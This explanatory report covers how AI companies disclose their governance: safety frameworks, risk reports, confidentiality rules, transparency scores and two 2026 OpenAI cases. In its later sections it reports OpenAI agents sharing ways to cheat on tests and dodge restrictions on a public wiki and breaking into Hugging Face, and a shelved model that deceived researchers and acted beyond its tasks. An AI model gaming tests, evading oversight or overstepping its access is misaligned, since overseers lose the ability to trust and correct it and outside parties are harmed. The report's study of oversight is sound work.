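# What AI companies disclose about their governance, and whether insiders and outside experts can speak about it

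## What is AI governance inside a company, and who can see it?

AI governance inside a company is the set of rules, offices and procedures by which an AI developer decides how to train, test, secure and release its models. It determines who runs the safety tests, who reads the results, who can stop a launch, and how much the public is told. Developers wrote most of these rules themselves, and Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, still describes its own as "a voluntary framework". Governments have begun to require some of this work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to a California statute and a European Union code of practice.

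The central document is usually a safety framework, a company's published rules on what dangers it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set level of risk. Anyone can read the framework, but it is harder to find out whether the company followed it in a particular case. Most of the evidence is in internal test reports and memos, and the people who have read those have often signed contracts that limit what they may repeat. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. They wanted companies to publish more and the law to protect insiders who report problems and outsiders who test the models.

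### From the tests to the system card

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes in detail how the company says it decides whether to release a new model. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, so the details may change. It was still applying the April 2025 text that September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the framework's highest risk level for the first time.

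OpenAI first tests a model for three dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff run automated tests, each with a score, set in advance, that signals a possible danger. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They put the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI doesn't have to tell the public anything at this stage, though it sometimes volunteers a warning, as it did in August about Astra. The testers and the model's builders know the results. An outside evaluator may also know some of them, if OpenAI has decided that the model needs deeper testing and has found someone to do it.

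The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for more evidence, for example from experts who attack the model by hand. The framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, such as by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. A Critical model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the harm could come about, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. After reviewing both reports, the group recommends release, asks for further tests of the safeguards, or proposes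 stronger safeguards or a narrower launch. The public still sees none of this, but employees outside the group can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. That person may accept the remaining risk, reject the group's advice, or act without the group; OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". One argument for this arrangement is that it makes one identifiable person answerable for the launch. But the same executives also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, so the advisers depend on the people they advise for their positions. In its newer framework, OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that judgement fail. This would be the most useful record for anyone trying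 to reconstruct the decision. The public can expect an account of the reasoning at launch, but OpenAI does not promise to release the record itself.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the executives. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a launch decision. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore gets much of its information from the people it oversees, unless it asks for more or someone else provides it. The briefings are not on OpenAI's list of what it will publish.

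The last document is the system card, a report that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. For major launches, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of the testing, the results for each tracked danger and its reasons for going ahead, plus the safeguards if the model is above the High threshold. It reserves the right to summarise or redact this information to protect intellectual property or safety. The safety reason is legitimate, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone repeat the work, but readers may be unable to judge what was removed. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for risk reports, which are periodic accounts of the overall danger Anthropic's models pose and the measures against it. The policy has its own rules on redaction and outside review.

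The public can learn less about a company's decision to withhold a model or use it internally than about a launch. OpenAI ties its disclosures to deployment, so a model that executives hold back may never get a system card, and outsiders depend on the company to announce the decision. Companies sometimes make such announcements, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported one on November 30, 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release. The Preparedness Framework covers internal agents that represent a large jump in capability, but OpenAI normally publishes a system card only when customers get the model.

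### Rule, record and outcome

All of this is what OpenAI says it does. Checking it requires other kinds of evidence, and the different kinds are easy to confuse. A published rule is what a company publicly says it will do. An internal record is what its people wrote down while making a particular decision. A documented outcome is evidence, available to people outside the company, of what it did in a particular case and what followed. Suppose a company makes the commitment "we test every model before release" and launches a model on March 6.

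| Evidence | What it might look like | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | The sentence itself, in a safety framework on the company's website | Anyone |
| Internal record | A test report of March 3, with a note that one cyberattack test crashed and nobody reran it; the safety group's advice to go ahead; an executive's approval on March 5 | The staff involved, the executives, the board committee if it asks, an outside reviewer if the contract allows |
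| Documented outcome | An evaluator's public report that it tested the launched version in February, or the company's later admission that it had tested only an older version | Anyone |

The rule gives the public a standard to hold the company to, but its strictness depends on the wording. "Model" may not include updates to existing products, and "release" may not include use by the company's own staff. "Test" could mean an afternoon of automated questions or a month of attacks by specialists, so a company could comply and still launch something it has barely examined.

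The internal record would answer most of these questions. In the invented case, it would show that the company tested the model, but incompletely, so neither "kept" nor "broken" describes its commitment very well. But people who expect a superior or a lawyer to read a memo may leave their doubts out of it.

A system card is better evidence than a promise, but it is not proof. It concerns a particular case and anyone can read it, so it counts towards a documented outcome, but the company wrote it and chose what to include. It becomes stronger evidence once someone independent has confirmed part of it. The public also cannot establish whether the company kept its promises by testing the released product. If outside researchers found that the invented model helps with cyberattacks, they would have shown that it is dangerous, but not that the company skipped its tests, because the company might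 have run them, seen the same result and accepted the risk. The lack of a documented outcome does not prove a breach either, since the company may have done what it promised and published nothing about it.

### The people who see inside

Because so much depends on internal records, it matters who has read them.

Employees are the largest group, and how much they see varies widely. An engineer who ran the cyberattack tests knows the results but may know nothing about the biological tests, while a colleague in another department may have only the summary that OpenAI lets staff request. All of them depend on the company for their pay. Former employees no longer do, but their inside knowledge ends on the day they leave, and some contractual duties still bind them.

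Contracted experts, such as consultants, advisers and red-teamers, work for the company without being employees. Red-teamers look for ways to make a model misbehave before users find them. Contracted experts typically see only a small part of the company's governance. A biologist might spend a week grading a model's answers about pathogens and never learn whether the company acted on the grades.

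Outside reviewers are organisations that a company lets in to assess its models or practices, usually under a contract. OpenAI named four of them in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab whose staff will spend six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can read models' raw reasoning and some unpublished evaluations while there. Transluce warns that this is not comparable to an employee's access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more. Another of the four, the testing organisation Apollo Research, has a team of six there for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.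 In return, OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Board members have the strongest formal powers but often the least contact with daily work. They can demand a document that an engineer could never get, if they know it exists. Outside reviewers can help them find out. The committee at OpenAI will receive Transluce's complete findings, though OpenAI may ask for redactions in the public version. In addition to its board, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose job is to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees are independent of management and investors and own no shares in the company.

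### What an insider may say

Two contract terms are mainly responsible for keeping insiders quiet, and public debate often confuses them. A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids revealing non-public information, whether flattering or not. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it rests only on public information. Suppose a former employee of an AI company writes, "Its published framework lets the chief executive overrule the safety group, and I think that is reckless." This would breach a non-disparagement clause but not a confidentiality agreement, because the fact about the framework is public and the rest is opinion. If the same person wrote that the company's unpublished tests went very well, that would breach only the confidentiality agreement.

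A company can defend a confidentiality clause more easily than a ban on criticism. Trade secrets, customers' data and details that would help an attacker are ordinary reasons for confidentiality, but none of them justifies banning criticism based on public documents. The wording of actual clauses varies, and some may be unenforceable. Confidentiality alone can also make criticism less persuasive, because a critic can call a launch reckless but cannot share the internal memo that would support the claim.

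Whistleblowing means that a person with inside knowledge reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it, such as a compliance office, a regulator, a legislator or the press. Only some of these reports are protected disclosures, which the law shields from punishment depending on what they contain, who receives them and who makes them. Company policies make similar distinctions. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says staff and contractors may always take a concern to an outside authority in good faith, without telling the company first, but it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. A tester who sent the invented company's March 3 report to the state attorney general would therefore be much better protected than one who sent it to a newspaper, though OpenAI notes that European Union law protects public disclosure in limited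 circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, most obviously by dismissal or demotion. OpenAI's definition also covers subtler forms, such as a pattern of isolating the person who spoke up, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Former employees and outsiders can't be fired, but they may be sued or lose future contracts. The hard cases depend on motive. If a tester gets a poor review a month after complaining about a launch, the manager may be punishing the complaint or may think the work was bad, and the emails that would show which are also internal records.

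## What do AI companies publish about their governance?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. They promised to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, though Anthropic had published its own several months earlier. Their other publications vary widely. Most release a system card, or a shorter "model card", with a new model, and Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports.

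The scores in the table's last column come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared each framework with the risk management they would expect in an industry such as aviation or nuclear power. They scored the versions in force in 2025, so Anthropic's figures are for version 2.2 of its policy, not the current 3.4.

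| Company | Safety framework | Reports on models and risks | Score: overall (governance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026); *Frontier Compliance Framework* (December 2025) | System cards; risk reports every three to six months, including one in August 2026 | 34% (49%) |
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which OpenAI plans to revise; *Frontier Governance Framework* | System cards for major launches | 33% (35%) |
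| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework* (first version May 2024) | Model cards | 20% (12%) |
| Meta | *Frontier AI Framework* (first version February 2025) | Model cards | 21% (15%) |
| xAI | Final version August 2025, after a draft | A commitment to share test results, though xAI released Grok 4 without a model card | 16% (16%) |

The governance score reflects how clearly a framework sets out who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks the work. Of the twelve companies in the study, only Anthropic described in detail an executive whose job is to manage these risks. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, receives reports that the company has broken its policy, and interprets the policy when the wording is unclear. The other four companies in the table had no such post in their frameworks.

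Some information about company structure comes from legal agreements. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that left its nonprofit foundation in control of the new for-profit company. The foundation also had to appoint another director who does not sit on the for-profit's board, and it chose the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of the company, two of the foundation's eleven directors are now not on the for-profit's board. The critics see a conflict of interest because the other nine owe duties to both the charitable mission and the investors, though these shared directors are meant to bring the mission into the business.

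Anthropic also keeps a public list of its voluntary commitments and how it says it meets them, last updated in July 2026. It plans to repeat its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) every year, with a closing commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Apart from that commentary, both are the company's own accounts of its performance.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. In early versions, Anthropic firmly promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained that promise.

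Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that promise with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not commit to doing the things on the second list alone. For AI that could automate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work, and examine its models for dangerous tendencies. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could complete all of them without meeting its own recommendation.

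Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in building a highly capable model.

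*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving a personal view rather than Anthropic's, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. It replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises that Anthropic would not follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

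Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and the current version is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). With each revision, the company publishes a marked-up copy and a list of changes. These records help because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders who see only a framework's new text cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

#### What a risk report must contain

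Anthropic's risk reports must cover every model it offers to the public. They must also cover a model used only inside the company if Anthropic decides it poses significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. High-stakes misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend in a setting where it could do great damage. Any model that does large-scale research without human direction automatically counts as posing significantly greater risk. The information in a report may be up to 30 days old on publication.

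For each type of danger, Anthropic must describe how the harm could come about, what its tests found, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The next report must disclose notable departures from the safeguards described in the last one and any missed goals on the company's published safety roadmap. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and then send it to the board and the Trust.

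Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case on misalignment from eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. One section covers how the argument could fail, for example because models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, and it refers to one model only as "Model 2".

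#### What Anthropic may redact

Anthropic gives four reasons for redaction (legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and says there may be others. It must disclose each redaction in the public version and tries to give a short reason, but it warns that the reason will often be very general.

At least 200 employees receive the full report. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance did, but Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. The wider staff now get a version with minimal redactions. The change has a drawback, because the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

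#### When Anthropic needs an outside review

Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The redactions must be so heavy that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that they are. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

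Combining the conditions makes some sense, since outside experts can criticise a nearly complete report without special access. But if a model helps with biological weapons and falls below the threshold for automated research, a heavily redacted report on it would need no outside review unless the Trust asked for one.

The threshold is hard to apply. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI merely making up for a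 slowdown elsewhere, so AI could be doing a large share of the research without the company crossing the threshold.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. In a system card dated the previous day, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, as Zinner notes, but they leave it unclear which models now count under the rule on outside review, because that rule applies to reports that cover a highly capable *model*, while the filing concerns the pace of the whole company. Anthropic does sometimes allow outside review when it doesn't have to. METR's *Review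 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers part of the August report, which Anthropic published before it declared the threshold met.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now require companies to disclose some of this, but much of the information required by each set goes to officials and not to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the rules' provisions.

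| Rules | Start date | For the public | For the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the risks from internal use, every quarter; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2, 2025, when the duties behind it began | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where managing the risk requires them | The framework; a report on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
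| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A safety framework that covers internal use | Summaries of the risks from internal use, every quarter |

The European code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, is binding on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Signing the code is one way for them to show that they comply with the Act.

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation, and vague wording in a framework makes one harder to prove. A company also has some choice over which promises it puts in the legally required document.

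Anthropic uses separate documents for its legal and voluntary commitments. It describes the *Frontier Compliance Framework* as its response to California's SB 53 and other regulation, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as its view of best practice. The framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the policy has no thresholds. The policy contains the risk reports, the safety roadmap and the rules on outside review. If Anthropic published a risk report two months late, it would break the policy but not necessarily the framework.

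California's SB 53 also does not require companies to let third parties evaluate their models, although companies must disclose how far third parties took part in their risk assessments. Outside testing is therefore largely voluntary, which makes companies' commitments on review more important than they might appear, and easier to withdraw.

### How the published documents score

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing risks, reducing risks, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. One of them made the first assessment in each group, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider", because outsiders can check whether a company has kept a firm commitment.

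The median score was 18%. Anthropic and OpenAI led with 34% and 33%, and no company reached 50% in any group. Low scores were to be expected, because the researchers deliberately set a high standard based on industries with decades of experience. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which may be a more useful figure. Much of the shortfall was therefore in things that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

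The companies were weakest in important areas. Almost none committed to looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

It is hard to guess how version 3 of Anthropic's policy would score under the same method. Risk reports and outside review would probably raise its score, but dropping the firm promise not to deploy would probably lower it.

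Rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here because Meta's framework was more explicit about how disasters might unfold. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considered research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover much more than safety, from the sources of training data to the effects of the finished product. The researchers asked the companies to submit reports, collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and let companies clarify their practices. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. xAI, new to the index, tied for last place with 14 points, while IBM scored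 95.

The fall in the average probably overstates the change in the companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made some of the old ones stricter, and changed which companies it covered. Yet some of the decline was real. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

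Much of the index has little to do with governance. A company that hides where it bought its data, for example, may still test carefully for biological risks. The index's findings on testing are more relevant. Wan and colleagues found that companies published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or repeated an answer from its training data.

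Both studies grade companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company would score well with a detailed framework that it ignored, and badly with a short framework and excellent private procedures. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also gave companies credit for having a process without being able to judge whether it worked, so a danger threshold set far too high could still earn points.

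### Models used only inside the company

Companies make most of their disclosures when they release a model to the public, but a model can do harm before then. AI developers increasingly use their most capable models to write code, generate training data and run experiments. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could manipulate safety research, hide weaknesses in software or corrupt the training of its successors.

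Anthropic's policy requires some disclosure about internal models before any launch. If Anthropic itself determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. California, New York and the European code also address internal use. But according to Charnock and colleagues, neither California's SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose or make public.

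They propose a list of questions on what internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has, and who may use them for what. They would include a model that customers can also use if it does sensitive work inside the company, since its public release reveals little about that work. For companies unwilling to answer everything, they give priority to four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
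- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in areas such as cyberattacks
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. It would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. The fixed schedule matters because an internal model can change continuously without having a launch date. Some companies already publish such information. Anthropic revealed that it had tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

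The proposal has drawbacks, and its proponents discuss several of them. If a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up in response. A detailed description of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. Publishing summaries would reduce both problems but leave the public with less to check. Compulsory publication might discourage a company from examining itself closely, since it would have to disclose what it found. The researchers did not estimate how much staff time and money the reports would take.

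They also concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written claim could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, because a false claim about an internal model might never come to light unless someone with access contradicted it. As a partial remedy, they point to METR's 2026 assessment of the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which let METR examine their strongest internal models.

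## Do published rules show what companies actually do?

Published rules show what companies do only to a limited extent. Outsiders can learn from a published rule what to look for, but they can seldom see enough to judge whether a company followed it. The scores in the previous section are based on the wording of companies' documents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had acted on promises they made to the US government.

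### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the government set up no system for checking them.

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. One question was whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from insiders. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the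 whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the early signatories' existing practices, though large AI developers may also simply publish more.

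| Commitment | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
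| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk listed |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
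| Securing model weights | 23% | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reached 67%, apart from a disputed score for Palantir |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model. The study gives two averages for the commitment to secure weights, 17% in its abstract and 23% elsewhere, because it lists Palantir at zero in the text and 100% in the detailed table. Weight security is the weakest area by either average.

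The study's main limit is that a company could score zero either because it did nothing or because it published too little about what it did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they had good reasons to keep some of the rest private. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and companies may not be free to release some of the information they share with governments.

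How strongly a zero suggests inaction therefore depends on the subject. A company can run an excellent insider-threat programme without outsiders knowing, but it can hardly keep secret a scheme that rewards members of the public for reporting flaws, because they need to know about it to take part. So the eight zeros for rewards are stronger evidence of inaction than the low scores on weight security.

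The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a constructive step even if its other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also cannot show that a commitment changed anything, since a company might have taken the same step without it.

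The researchers did not simply accept companies' claims that they had met their commitments. Meta claimed credit for sharing information because it published material about its models, but the researchers gave that point only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its program for rewarding people who find software flaws, but had not specified that it covered the company's AI systems. To avoid such disputes, Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilling them, and that companies report within about six months on what they did for each one.

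All of this evidence comes from companies' descriptions of their normal practices. Two cases from 2026 involve specific events. OpenAI kept quiet about one and could reasonably expect praise for the other.

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) began using a German-language wiki for programmers as a message board. They shared ways to cheat on tests OpenAI was giving them and to get around its restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE, they made their first successful edit on May 24, and a moderator noticed the edits in June and started deleting them. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site the way a person would, and the edits stopped the next day.

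OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki that summer. In July, it disclosed that other agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, then wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan later said that OpenAI had refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*).

Two outsiders found the activity in late August. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) identifies them as Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. Without a tip-off or access to OpenAI's systems, they were searching the open web for signs of agents misbehaving and found more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the story only after Reuters published it on September 4.

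It is unclear how long OpenAI had known. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial, as described in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), does not cover the executives. Nolan also wrote, in October, that the company had reportedly known for months. The June visits fit that account because they began almost eleven weeks before the Reuters story, but they do not prove it. A network address does not show who was looking, what they understood or whether they told anyone senior.

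#### What the rules required

OpenAI's silence did not clearly break any published promise. Its Preparedness Framework ties disclosure to launches, and the agents were using the wiki during testing. OpenAI said it had historically "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be covered in publications such as system cards. Nolan found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told her that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover such events. European law may have required a report to officials, but not to the public.

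OpenAI said in its defence that the behaviour resembled misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. This argument has some merit. Models often behave oddly in testing, and a company that published every case would make the important ones hard to find and look worse than a rival that published none.

But the argument works better for behaviour that stays inside a company's own systems. Stan argues that OpenAI published general categories of risk while withholding actual instances. A reader who learns that a model sometimes evades oversight would not guess that thousands of edits had appeared on somebody else's website. The people who ran the wiki also had a practical reason to know whose agents were responsible, and a research paper published months later would not have helped the moderator who was deleting the pages.

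#### What OpenAI disclosed afterwards

On September 16, OpenAI published voluntary rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describe the kinds of behaviour it will report, how it will handle disclosures and what each report will contain. It also released six reports with them on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The rules give the public a clearer standard to hold OpenAI to, but the company adopted them only after outsiders had exposed the wiki, and it still decides which incidents qualify.

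OpenAI had also been reviewing its agents' past activity since the Hugging Face breach, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity". Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies were among them.

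The figure counts notices, not break-ins, and does not show how many organisations suffered damage. But it does suggest that outsiders can detect little by themselves. Von Arx and Slade Byrd found their case because the agents had left thousands of messages on a public page. Most of what an agent does on a private network leaves no public trace, so the public depends on the developer to search its own logs and announce what it finds.

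### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The public learned most of the details of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation from the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, the new model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

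| Question | What the public could establish |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI cancel the launch? | Yes. OpenAI confirmed it |
| Why? | OpenAI gave safety as the reason; the specific failures came from press reports |
| How badly did the model do, and what score would have been enough? | Not from OpenAI's statement or the press accounts |
| Did the Safety Advisory Group recommend the decision, or did executives reach it without the group? | Not from OpenAI's statement or the press accounts |
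| Would OpenAI go on using the model internally? | Not from OpenAI's statement or the press accounts |

OpenAI's published rules do not fill these gaps. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three dangers, and deception is not one of them, so readers cannot tell from it how much deception in a test should stop a launch. OpenAI also usually publishes a system card at launch, but this launch was cancelled.

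Still, the cancellation is better evidence of OpenAI's conduct than a promise would be, because the company gave up a major product while it was releasing new models every few weeks. Dismissing the decision merely because the test results are private would be unfair.

But OpenAI might also have held the model back for commercial reasons, since a model that ignores instructions and uses applications without permission is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the models it did release. It launched a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz, but without the shelved model's results, outsiders cannot judge how much had improved. The secrecy also hurts OpenAI, because it cannot prove that it was being careful.

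### Why outcomes are hard to document

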